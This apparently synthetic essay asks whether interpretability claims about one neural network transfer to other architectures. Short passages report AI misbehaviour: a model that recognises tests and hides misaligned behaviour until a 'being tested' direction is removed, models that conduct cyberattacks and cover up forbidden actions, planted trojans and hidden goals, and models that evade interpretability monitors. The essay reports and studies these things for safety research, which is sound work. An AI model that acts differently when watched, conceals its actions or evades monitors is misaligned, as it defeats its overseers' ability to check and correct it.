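# How much of a neural network must be understood for interpretability claims to transfer across architectures

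## What it means for an interpretability claim to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations. Researchers pick out part of a trained network and try to work out what it does. The work is slow, so they almost never explain a whole network. They explain one neuron, or the few dozen components behind one task, and then often make broader claims about other networks or about how good their tools are. Researchers disagree over whether explaining a part can support such claims. To judge that, we first need to define what a "part" is and what should carry over from one network to the next.

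### The parts of a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The architecture is the set of operations and how they connect. Training sets the weights. The numbers that flow through the network on a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is one entry in a layer's activations. "Component" is a loose term for any part that a researcher can single out and study.

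Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives each possible next token a score, its logit. Between input and output it keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies information across in proportion. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

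$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have written to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because everything adds, a researcher can split the stream into contributions, one per component, and look at each alone.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Single neurons make poor stand-ins for features. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron that responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. One explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so several features share each neuron. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull them apart again. An SAE is a second, small network that learns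 to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present and $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. To test the claim, they interfere with the network and watch the output. An ablation shows whether a component matters by removing its contribution, either setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. An interchange intervention gives a better idea of what the component matters for, by giving it the activation it has on a different input. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", researchers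 can run it on the same sentence about Italy, record one component's activation, and insert that activation into the run about France. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", the component was carrying information about the country.

### The architectures

A claim about an attention head does not literally apply to a network without attention heads, so it helps to know which components each architecture has.

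Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, apply the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, so one detector runs at every location. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring values. The classic design has no component that corresponds to an attention head.

Transformers come in variants, and the difference that matters most here concerns attention. Each head computes a query (what a position is looking for), keys (what the earlier positions offer as a match) and values (what it will copy). In multi-head attention every head has its own set:

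$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

where $d$ is the size of a head and the softmax turns match scores into weights that sum to one. In grouped-query attention, $r$ query heads share one set of keys and values, so $K_i$ and $V_i$ become $K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$ and $V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compares models of both types. Pythia-1.4B has 16 full heads in each layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only 2 key-value heads, so ablating one key-value head disturbs six query heads at once. Even between two transformers, then, "one head" need not be the same amount of network.

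State-space models such as Mamba do without attention. They are recurrent: they read the text in order and update a hidden state as they go. In simplified form,

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $s_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, which lets the model keep some information and drop the rest. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution over the current position and the three before it, plus a gate that scales the output. It does have a residual stream, which makes it a closer relative of the transformer than the equations suggest. RWKV, another recurrent design, builds its update from a simplified form of attention.

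Mixture-of-experts models are usually transformers in which many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace a single MLP, and a router picks a few experts for each activation. Barez and colleagues point out that this complicates interventions, because changing an activation in one layer can change which experts are picked in later layers, and the researcher then sees the direct effect of the change mixed with the effect of the different routing.

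Diffusion models generate an image or text by starting from noise and removing it over many passes. These repeated passes distinguish the design, since the network itself may well be a transformer. Much interpretability work measures behaviour by the predicted next token. That measure does not directly fit a diffusion language model, which fills in several positions at a time.

### Two circuits as running examples

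The best-known circuit completes a sequence of the form "A B ... A" with "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a pair of attention heads in different layers does this. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position. When A appears again, the later head, the induction head proper, uses this information to attend to the token that followed A before, which is B, and raises B's logit. The rule doesn't rely on memorised phrases, since it works for any A and B, including random tokens the model can never have seen together. The circuit needs two layers, and researchers found no induction heads in one-layer models.

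Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, and in the larger ones a full analysis of the weights was too complicated. They therefore counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random text, it attends to the token that came next after the current token's previous occurrence and makes that next token more likely as output. These behavioural tests establish what a head in a new network does, but not whether it does so in the same way as the heads in the small models.

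The other example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In Venkatesh's version, the model is given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should answer "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

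Wang and colleagues' explanation involves 26 of the 144 heads, which together carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) use that signal to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Some induction heads also help to signal the repetition, so a component known from one task can play a role in another.

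### Findings, methods and rankings

"It transfers" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A finding transfers when the same mechanism exists in another network. Olah and colleagues studied neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles, and they also saw such curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They rated the evidence as anecdotal, and although the architectures differ, all are convolutional.

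A method transfers when the same technique works on another network, regardless of what it finds there. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied ablation, interchange interventions and automatic circuit search, all familiar from transformers, to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. In a transformer, information passes between positions only through attention. In Mamba it passes through the convolution and the hidden state, so the researchers adapted the techniques to block this flow by replacing the input to the convolution, which also feeds the hidden state. Several tests indicated that layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck for indirect object identification, and that its convolution shifts each name one position forward. Wang and colleagues describe a similar shift in GPT-2 small, where previous-token heads copy information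 about the first "John" to the token after it. The method transferred to Mamba, but a list of 26 attention heads could not have, because Mamba has no attention heads.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats the transfer of methods and the transfer of conclusions as separate questions. A ranking of methods can also transfer, if the better of two methods on one network is also the better one on another. Wang and colleagues got noisy results on GPT-2 small when they replaced attention heads' outputs with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so they used average outputs instead. That ranking, from one network, would transfer to Mamba if averages also worked better than zeros there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's experiments do not settle this, since they compared zeros with interchange interventions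 and aimed to find the important layers rather than the better method.

Benchmarks rank interpretability methods on a larger scale. *MIB* (2025), for example, uses IOI as one of its tasks. A top ranking shows only that a method outperformed the others on the networks tested. Venkatesh argues that developers of interpretability tools should benchmark across architecture families and not only across model sizes.

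The three kinds of transfer depend on one another. Confirming a finding in a second network requires a method that works there, and if the method doesn't detect the mechanism, the mechanism may be missing or the method may have failed. Testing whether a ranking of two methods transfers requires both methods to run on both networks. But a method can work in the second network and correctly show that the finding does not hold there.

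### Weak and strong universality

How much we should expect interpretability claims to transfer depends on how similar networks become when they learn similar things. The claim that they do become similar is called universality. It is usually traced to *Zoom In*, where it is the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers could compile and consult a kind of periodic table of visual features if universality held in the strongest sense, but would have to pick a few socially important models to study if it were mostly false.

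*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality claim into a weak and a strong form. Weak universality holds that similar mechanisms recur in different networks, though each network may build them from different features and components. Strong universality holds that the features and circuits themselves are the same. Barez and colleagues describe this as internal representations converging on one shared form.

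Their experiment shows the difference well. They trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group; addition on a clock with 113 hours is one such task. The networks turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiply them, and score every candidate answer $c$ by how close the product comes to matching it. On the clock the matrices are rotations, and the score is

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

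which peaks when $c$ is the right answer. Any whole-number frequency $k$ from 1 to 112 will do. The algorithm appeared consistently, across groups and across architectures. Which matrices a network used (on the clock, which frequencies) varied considerably, and so did their number and the order in which it learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others. One should be a little careful here. The task offers many equally good solutions, which is just where arbitrary choices are likely, and language may leave less room for them.

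There is less evidence from language models, but it tends to support the same conclusion. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that only 1–5% of neurons had a match across GPT-2 models that started from different random weights, although neurons that mix several features may have hidden some matches. Barez and colleagues find that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. They note that the evidence for strong universality comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and that recent studies have found those results fragile.

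If only the weak form holds, someone who has explained IOI in one model can reasonably look for a similar algorithm in the next, but will have to find the heads or other components that implement it again. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the implementation can vary with architecture, random seed and training settings.

### How things stand

Most of the evidence comes from a few families of model. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the "overwhelming majority" of the research concerns transformers, and that it therefore does not distinguish findings specific to transformers from general ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) points out that models with multi-head attention dominate that literature, while developers increasingly deploy grouped-query models. The type of attention may well affect the results. To do 80% damage to IOI performance,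 Venkatesh had to ablate between two and five heads in the Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, but only one in each Qwen2.5 model, which uses grouped-query attention. The two families also differ in training data, training recipe and tokenization, so the type of attention is not the only possible cause.

Evidence for transfer beyond transformers is patchy. Reports on Mamba conflict. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites it as an example of similar mechanisms in a different architecture, while *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Researchers have adapted knowledge editing, circuit analysis and a few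 other techniques to Mamba, RWKV and vision-language models, with varying success. There are still few large-scale circuit studies of modern convolutional networks, and work on the mechanisms of diffusion models has barely begun.

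## The arguments for and against judging by a part

How far researchers can generalize from one well-explained circuit depends first on the kind of claim they make. Understanding a part is much better evidence that something exists than that nothing else matters.

### Existence and absence

To show that a network contains a mechanism, researchers only have to find it. To show that nothing else in the network matters, they have to deal with everything else. Write $N$ for all the components of a network and $S$ for the part under study. The two claims are

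$$\exists\, S \subseteq N:\ S \text{ does the task} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall\, c \in N \setminus S:\ c \text{ makes no difference to the task}$$

A reader can accept that GPT-2 small has heads that copy the right name without knowing what most of its heads do, because this is only a claim that such heads exist. But the claim that only 26 particular heads matter is also a claim about the other 118 heads and the MLPs. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the explanation of indirect object identification leaves out the MLPs altogether.

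In practice the contrast is less clear. Researchers test a part by intervening on it inside the running network, so they need the rest of the network to be present, though they don't need to understand it. The rest can also mislead them through self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one, so a component that normally matters a lot can seem unimportant. Researchers also don't need to study every remaining component to support an absence claim. They can ablate everything outside $S$ at once and see whether the behaviour survives. But that test covers only the inputs they try, and a head that has no effect in 100,000 sentences about Mary and John may have one in other text.

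Finding a mechanism in one network doesn't prove that another network has it, but it can refute a general claim. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, found a counterexample to strong universality using only small networks. Similarly, one success shows that a method can find a certain kind of mechanism, and one clear failure shows that it doesn't always do so, but no number of successes shows that it misses nothing. A ranking of two methods describes how they usually compare, and a single part provides only one comparison.

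Many claims that matter for safety are claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden goal". A commenter under Gao's essay argues that answering questions about a model perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could overturn the answer, which cannot be done by examining only a part.

### Why a part might be enough

The most straightforward argument for working on parts concerns methods:

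1. A method for explaining networks is good if it finds what is really there.
2. In some parts of some networks researchers know what is there, because they put it there.
3. So they can test the method on those parts without understanding the rest.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and asked whether nine methods helped people identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. Across twelve trojans, even the better methods had an average success rate below 50%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes another test, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to look for it.

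The argument is valid within limits, but planted answers may be easier to find than those that training produces by itself. The Google DeepMind team praises the hidden-goal exercise but doubts that every winning approach would work on a real case, because the searchers had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and a sophisticated text search could do much of the work of finding them. If planted answers are easier to find, a method's failure to find them is more informative than its success.

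Another argument starts from what architectures have in common. Most language models predict the next token, and both transformers and Mamba have a residual stream. A technique that only reads the stream, or adds a direction to it, doesn't need attention heads, so one might expect a test on one model to hold for the others. But a common interface guarantees only that researchers can run the technique. The models can still be quite different inside, so the result may not hold. Diffusion language models also don't fully share the interface.

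The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim thinks the whole worry about architecture is overdone. The argument, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write a program that speaks English without machine learning, and nobody knows how GPT-2 does it.
2. Understanding the first such system will be much harder than understanding the second, as a first alien mind would be harder to understand than a second.
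3. So it is acceptable for a method to depend on one architecture, provided it gets researchers through the first case.

Heimersheim adds that an image model such as InceptionV1 would not count as the first case, because it seems much less capable than a language model.

Whether the second case is easier depends on what makes the first one hard. If the difficulty is that nobody knows what algorithms a language model uses, knowing one model's algorithms should help a lot with the next, at least if weak universality holds. But much of the work has to be repeated if the hard part is working out which components do what. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied IOI in Mamba, they had GPT-2 small's algorithm to compare with, but they still had to search the layers. So Heimersheim's premise is plausible, though understanding the first model may save less work than the alien comparison suggests.

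Lucius Bushnaq, one of three people who replied in the thread, agreed but still values methods that don't depend on architecture, for a different reason. Different architectures trained on the same data seem to learn somewhat similar algorithms, so a method that makes little reference to the architecture is more likely to be finding the algorithm rather than a quirk of how one design implements it. Bushnaq calls this a weakly promising sign, which seems right, because a method can also be general because it is shallow.

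A commenter called Jozdien replied that people who ask for general methods usually doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they are right, methods tied to these models will give a weaker understanding than they'd like. The Google DeepMind team argues that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look something like current language models. Someone who expects otherwise, the team adds, should be less enthusiastic about nearly all empirical safety work, not just this kind. Nobody can check this forecast about future designs by studying circuits.

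Bilal Chughtai, first author on the group experiments, suggested that one interpretable model at each level of capability might be enough, if there were a sufficient case for using that model over others. Findings about it would then not have to transfer. But the case would presumably be that the model is safe, which is an absence claim, so researchers would need to know much more about that model.

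### Why a part might mislead

Researchers tend to study the parts of a network that they can read, a criticism Casper has made at length. Too often, Casper argues, they treat a hypothesis about what their results mean as a conclusion. They also choose the measure of success for each paper, so they can pick one that flatters the method, and cherry-picked examples are common. The field then rewards methods for their best results, on mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. In Casper's judgment, none of the four papers accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in their titles tested its method in a way that an engineer would find convincing.

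It is easy to see how large the effect could be. Suppose a method explains 90% of the legible components in a network and 20% of the others, and that 30% of all components are legible. Researchers who study only legible components will report a success rate of 90%. For the network as a whole it is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

The numbers are invented, but researchers on both sides of the field report the pattern. Gao says randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits Gao's team isolates. The Google DeepMind team believes networks have some legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible structure.

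A recent reversal shows how judging by a part can go wrong. *Zoom In* presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and interpreted this as superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer accepts that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata says the team showed no other circuit of this kind, and reports never having seen another. Nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those dog neurons. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. If Cammarata is right, much of the field mistook a problem with one architecture for a fact about neural networks. Even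 if the old reading were correct, one circuit could show only that superposition occurs, not that it is why neurons in general are hard to interpret.

The same essay is also the best evidence that choosing legible parts does little harm. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain obscure. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters. If nearly all of a network is legible, then a part chosen for its legibility is still typical of the whole. This doesn't flatly contradict Gao, since knowing what a neuron responds to falls short of knowing how a circuit computes its answer, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,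 the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) says nobody knows whether the techniques apply to lab models with undisclosed architectures, but thinks it reasonable that at least some of the work carries over.

Another objection would apply even if the part were perfectly typical. Some researchers distinguish "weak" methods, which they trust because the methods have worked so far, from "strong" ones, which they trust because they have an argument, ideally a proof, for why the methods work. Success on transformers is evidence about other transformers, but only such an argument can show whether the results still apply to a new design. Defenders of empirical methods answer that most practical alignment techniques have held up well as models grew. They have, but a larger model of the same design is an easier test than a new design. A strong method would require something like the proposed "selection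 theorems", which would prove that certain interpretable structures arise across a wide range of architectures, so that researchers could make claims about a network before examining its internals.

A final question is whether understanding the parts of a network adds up to understanding the whole. In a discussion of Daniel Filan's proposal to make networks transparent mechanism by mechanism, one commenter argued that people understand laptops well, even though nobody can hold a whole laptop in mind, because they understand the components and build up from there. The other commenter replied that engineers developed laptops over many years, understanding each module as they went, whereas a network trained end to end is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had built one. Researchers have to infer where a trained network's modules begin and end and what each is for, which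 engineers already know for a device they designed. A correct account of one part doesn't show that researchers have divided up the rest correctly.

Developers could build networks module by module, but the second commenter expected such networks to be much less competitive than ones trained end to end. As a compromise, the commenter imagined training a moderately capable network, working out what its modules do, and using those modules in training a more capable one.

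### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of biology call the deeper problem here the extrapolator's circle. Researchers test a substance on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. But rats and people differ, so the result carries over only if the relevant mechanism is the same in both. To know that, it seems, researchers must already know the mechanism in people, in which case they don't need the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised the difficulty in 1996, and Daniel Steel uses the term in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

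Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states it with a three-step chain. Suppose that in population A, $X$ causes $Y$ by way of $Z$:

$$X \to Z \to Y$$

One could find out whether $X$ also causes $Y$ in population B by checking that $X \to Z$ and $Z \to Y$ both hold there. But this would make the study of A redundant, because the answer would come from B alone.

One way to avoid this problem is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott observes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this oddly makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because then they know of no differences. Many loose claims about what "language models" do are probably simple induction from one or two models.

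Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study, then compare the two systems only at stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. The best stages to compare are late ones that every effect must pass through (bottlenecks), because any important earlier difference will show there.

Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould. They cause cancer in rats but not, in the tests, in mice, so which animal is the better guide to humans? Researchers compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase is similar in all of them. In the second, mice detoxify the poison extremely well, while rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore the better model, and nobody had to trace the whole path to cancer in a human being. (Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether even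 this case escapes the circle.)

The induction circuit shows how this might work for networks. It has two steps between the text and the answer:

$$\text{earlier "A B"} \;\to\; \text{record at B that A came before} \;\to\; \text{retrieval of B at the second A} \;\to\; \text{higher logit for B}$$

Suppose researchers understand this circuit in a transformer and want to know whether a Mamba model does something similar. The two architectures move information between positions differently, so they are most likely to differ in the record. If the later retrieval is a bottleneck, researchers can test it without examining the record. They change the earlier text from "A B" to "A C" and check whether the information arriving at the second A changes from B to C. If it does, the steps before the retrieval are passing the information along, however they do it.

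The words "however they do it" are needed because, as Khosrowi explains, a change can get through to the bottleneck whether the earlier stages are similar or differ in ways that don't stop it. A toxicologist who wants to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer can ignore the difference, but an interpretability researcher often can't, because the difference is what the research is about. The comparison supports the claim that both models look up what followed A before, which is the sort of similarity that weak universality predicts, but not the claim that both keep a record at B's position. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the record itself.

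Bottlenecks are also hard to find, because a residual stream lets an early component write directly to the output, bypassing all the later ones. Before relying on the retrieval step, researchers should block it and check whether the preference for B disappears. If some of the preference survives, it has another route. This approach needs evidence like Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's that layer 39 is a bottleneck for IOI in Mamba.

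Even with a bottleneck, knowing that an effect exists in the second system is not the same as knowing its size. Khosrowi writes the outcome, in simplified form, as

$$Y = c + bX + gWX$$

so that a unit change in $X$ changes $Y$ by $b + gW$. Here $W$ is some property that strengthens or weakens the effect, and $g$ is how much it does so. Let $X$ be the ablation of one key-value head, $Y$ the damage to IOI, and $W$ the number of query heads that depend on the ablated head. In Venkatesh's models, $W$ is 1 for Pythia-1.4B and 6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It is tempting to measure the damage in Pythia and work out the damage in Qwen by putting in 6. But that requires $g$, which researchers can't estimate from Pythia, where $W$ never varies. They would have to experiment on a grouped-query model, and then they might as well measure the damage there directly.

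How serious the circle is depends on the target. Researchers can run any experiment they like on an open model, so they can take hypotheses from the first network and test them on the second. This isn't viciously circular, but the first explanation proves little by itself. The problem is much worse for a model that doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect already observed in the target from predicting one not yet observed there, and argues that comparative process tracing helps much less with prediction. If nobody has ever handed out bed nets in a region, no data from the region can show whether people there would hang them up or fish with them. Likewise, an untrained network has no activations to compare.

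### Full reverse engineering or useful partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to understand whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still left a large reconstruction error, self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and most techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, such as long chains of reasoning. Meanwhile, the useful results were coming from very incomplete understanding. The team concluded that most additional researchers would do more good by choosing a task whose solution on a current model would be evidence of progress towards safe AGI, and trying the simplest methods first.

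Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there took a direction in the model's activations that stood for being tested, subtracted it, and found misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody had to understand the rest of the model. But the result is an existence claim: the bad behaviour was there to find. Had the rate stayed at 0%, an equally incomplete understanding would have been weak evidence that the model was safe. (The subtracted direction might itself have contained something related to misalignment. The Google DeepMind team raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely.)

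The team expects methods to transfer more than findings. It argues that when a model is far from future systems, most insights into it are not directly useful, but they help to show which methods work. By default it advises against toy models and GPT-2 small, because researchers too easily end up studying their quirks. A task on today's model is still a part, however, and the team admits that researchers can overfit to it. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit plans to lie would do well on a test made of such plans but miss strategic deception.

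Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a full account of the mechanisms in its models, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The reasons have more to do with urgency than disappointment. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents need to be explained. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch less in future. A partial explanation is often enough for investigating an incident, because investigators want to know what drove one decision.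 Monitoring requires a fuller understanding, since a monitor that reads only part of the model may miss what happens elsewhere.

Gao's defence of the full programme depends on transfer. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should want knowledge that outlasts those models. If they know why a technique works, they can tell which changes would break it, or at least get some warning. Knowing only that it works is like fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away.

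Gao also thinks that progress is faster than critics allow. The IOI explanation contains 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also tests these explanations more strictly, by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than only over examples of the task. However, the team does this in new, sparse models that it trains to be interpretable. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, but until someone shows that they do, the comparison with IOI is between different kinds of network. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have come up with.

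One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold. The commenter asks what would still separate the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if the goal were only more reliable answers. Another commenter supplies a possible answer. If developers select models using an interpretability signal, they encourage models that evade the signal, and a deeper understanding may be harder to evade. A mathematician asks whether each small region of inputs might have a good explanation while the network as a whole has none. If so, even a complete set of partial explanations would not provide the kind of understanding that Gao wants.

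The reader who believes full understanding is impossible still wants the research to continue, and thinks many of its directions are more likely than the pragmatic ones to transfer to very different future systems.

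## Choosing the part and wording the claim

When researchers study only part of a network, their choice of part limits what they can say about other networks. An attention head is a bad choice for testing whether Mamba works like a transformer, because Mamba has no comparable part. The wording of the claim matters too, since two networks of the same design can be alike in only some respects.

### Candidate parts

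| Part | Cost | Counterparts elsewhere | What an explanation can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Low, since it is already there | Most designs have neurons, and researchers have compared them even between Pythia and Mamba | When one unit fires and what it adds, but little about a whole task |
| Attention head | Low for its attention pattern, higher for its effect | Other transformers, though a grouped-query head is not quite the same unit | How information moves between positions |
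| SAE feature | High, since each network needs its own SAE | Any network with activations, but someone has to match the two dictionaries | That a concept has a direction in the activations, unless the SAE created it |
| Task circuit | Highest, with many interventions and much human judgment | The algorithm may recur, but the list of components does not carry over | The steps behind one behaviour, on the inputs tested |
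| Activations at one layer | Low | Nearly every design has layers | That information is present, though the network may not use it |

Using neurons requires no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to change behaviour) all need a dictionary or labelled examples. In their tests on open models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

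Labelling thousands of parts has also become much cheaper. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then simulate the neuron's activations from the description. EleutherAI's Delphi system uses open models and only has them detect which texts activate the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this cut the cost about 150-fold.

What researchers learn from a neuron depends on whether they look at its input or its output. A neuron in an MLP adds to the residual stream

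$$\Delta h = a(x)\,w$$

where $a(x)$ is its activation on input $x$ and $w$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. One can explain when $a(x)$ is large, or what adding $w$ does, and the two explanations can be quite different. In *Part 1* of their work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron a jumble, but its output is the same in both cases.

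### What it means for two parts to correspond

Suppose researchers find that the first head in layer 3 of a model attends to the previous token. They have no reason to expect this of the first head in layer 3 of another model, even one with the same design and training data, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. So what could carry over? The cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a claim might generalise. With previous-token heads as the example, the claims would look like this:

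- Functional: every model in the group has heads that attend to the previous token.
- Developmental: these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training.
- Positional: they sit about halfway through the layers. (One can also claim an absolute position, such as layer 3.)
- Relational: they sit in the layer just before the induction heads.
- Configurational: their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

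Trott thinks only the functional axis is strictly necessary for saying that two components do the same thing. The other axes describe how far the resemblance goes, and a match on several of them makes it more plausible that the components really are the same. Induction heads match on several axes. They appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, work with previous-token heads, and tend to occupy similar relative positions.

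Trott suggests two reasons for this success. First, an induction head's job is described in terms of tokens, which the model works on directly, rather than a concept that people brought to the model. Second, the model learns to predict the next token, and looking up what followed the same token last time is an obvious way to do that. These reasons give researchers some guidance on which part to choose. By the same reasoning, the IOI circuit is a riskier choice because "indirect object" is a category from grammar, although keeping track of names also helps with prediction.

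To test the axes, Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open language models. The measure was the average share of attention that a head $h$ gives to the token immediately before the current one:

$$\frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \cdots + A_h(n,\,n-1)}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. Trott computed it on sentences from ten English stories for every head in four sizes of Pythia (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine random seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run.

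Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed. A single smooth curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the runs. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The position of the heads was much less regular than their timing. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, and their relative depth was only weakly consistent across model sizes. So the claim "previous-token heads appear after about 2 billion tokens" holds up in this family, but "they are in layer 3" fails even between two seeds of the same model.

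Trott's experiment doesn't show how far the developmental claim extends beyond Pythia. Trott calls the four model sizes different architectures, but they share one basic design and the same training data. The shared onset may come from the design, the data or the way the developers ran the training, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what happens to the model's predictions without them, so the functional claim still needs to be tested with an intervention.

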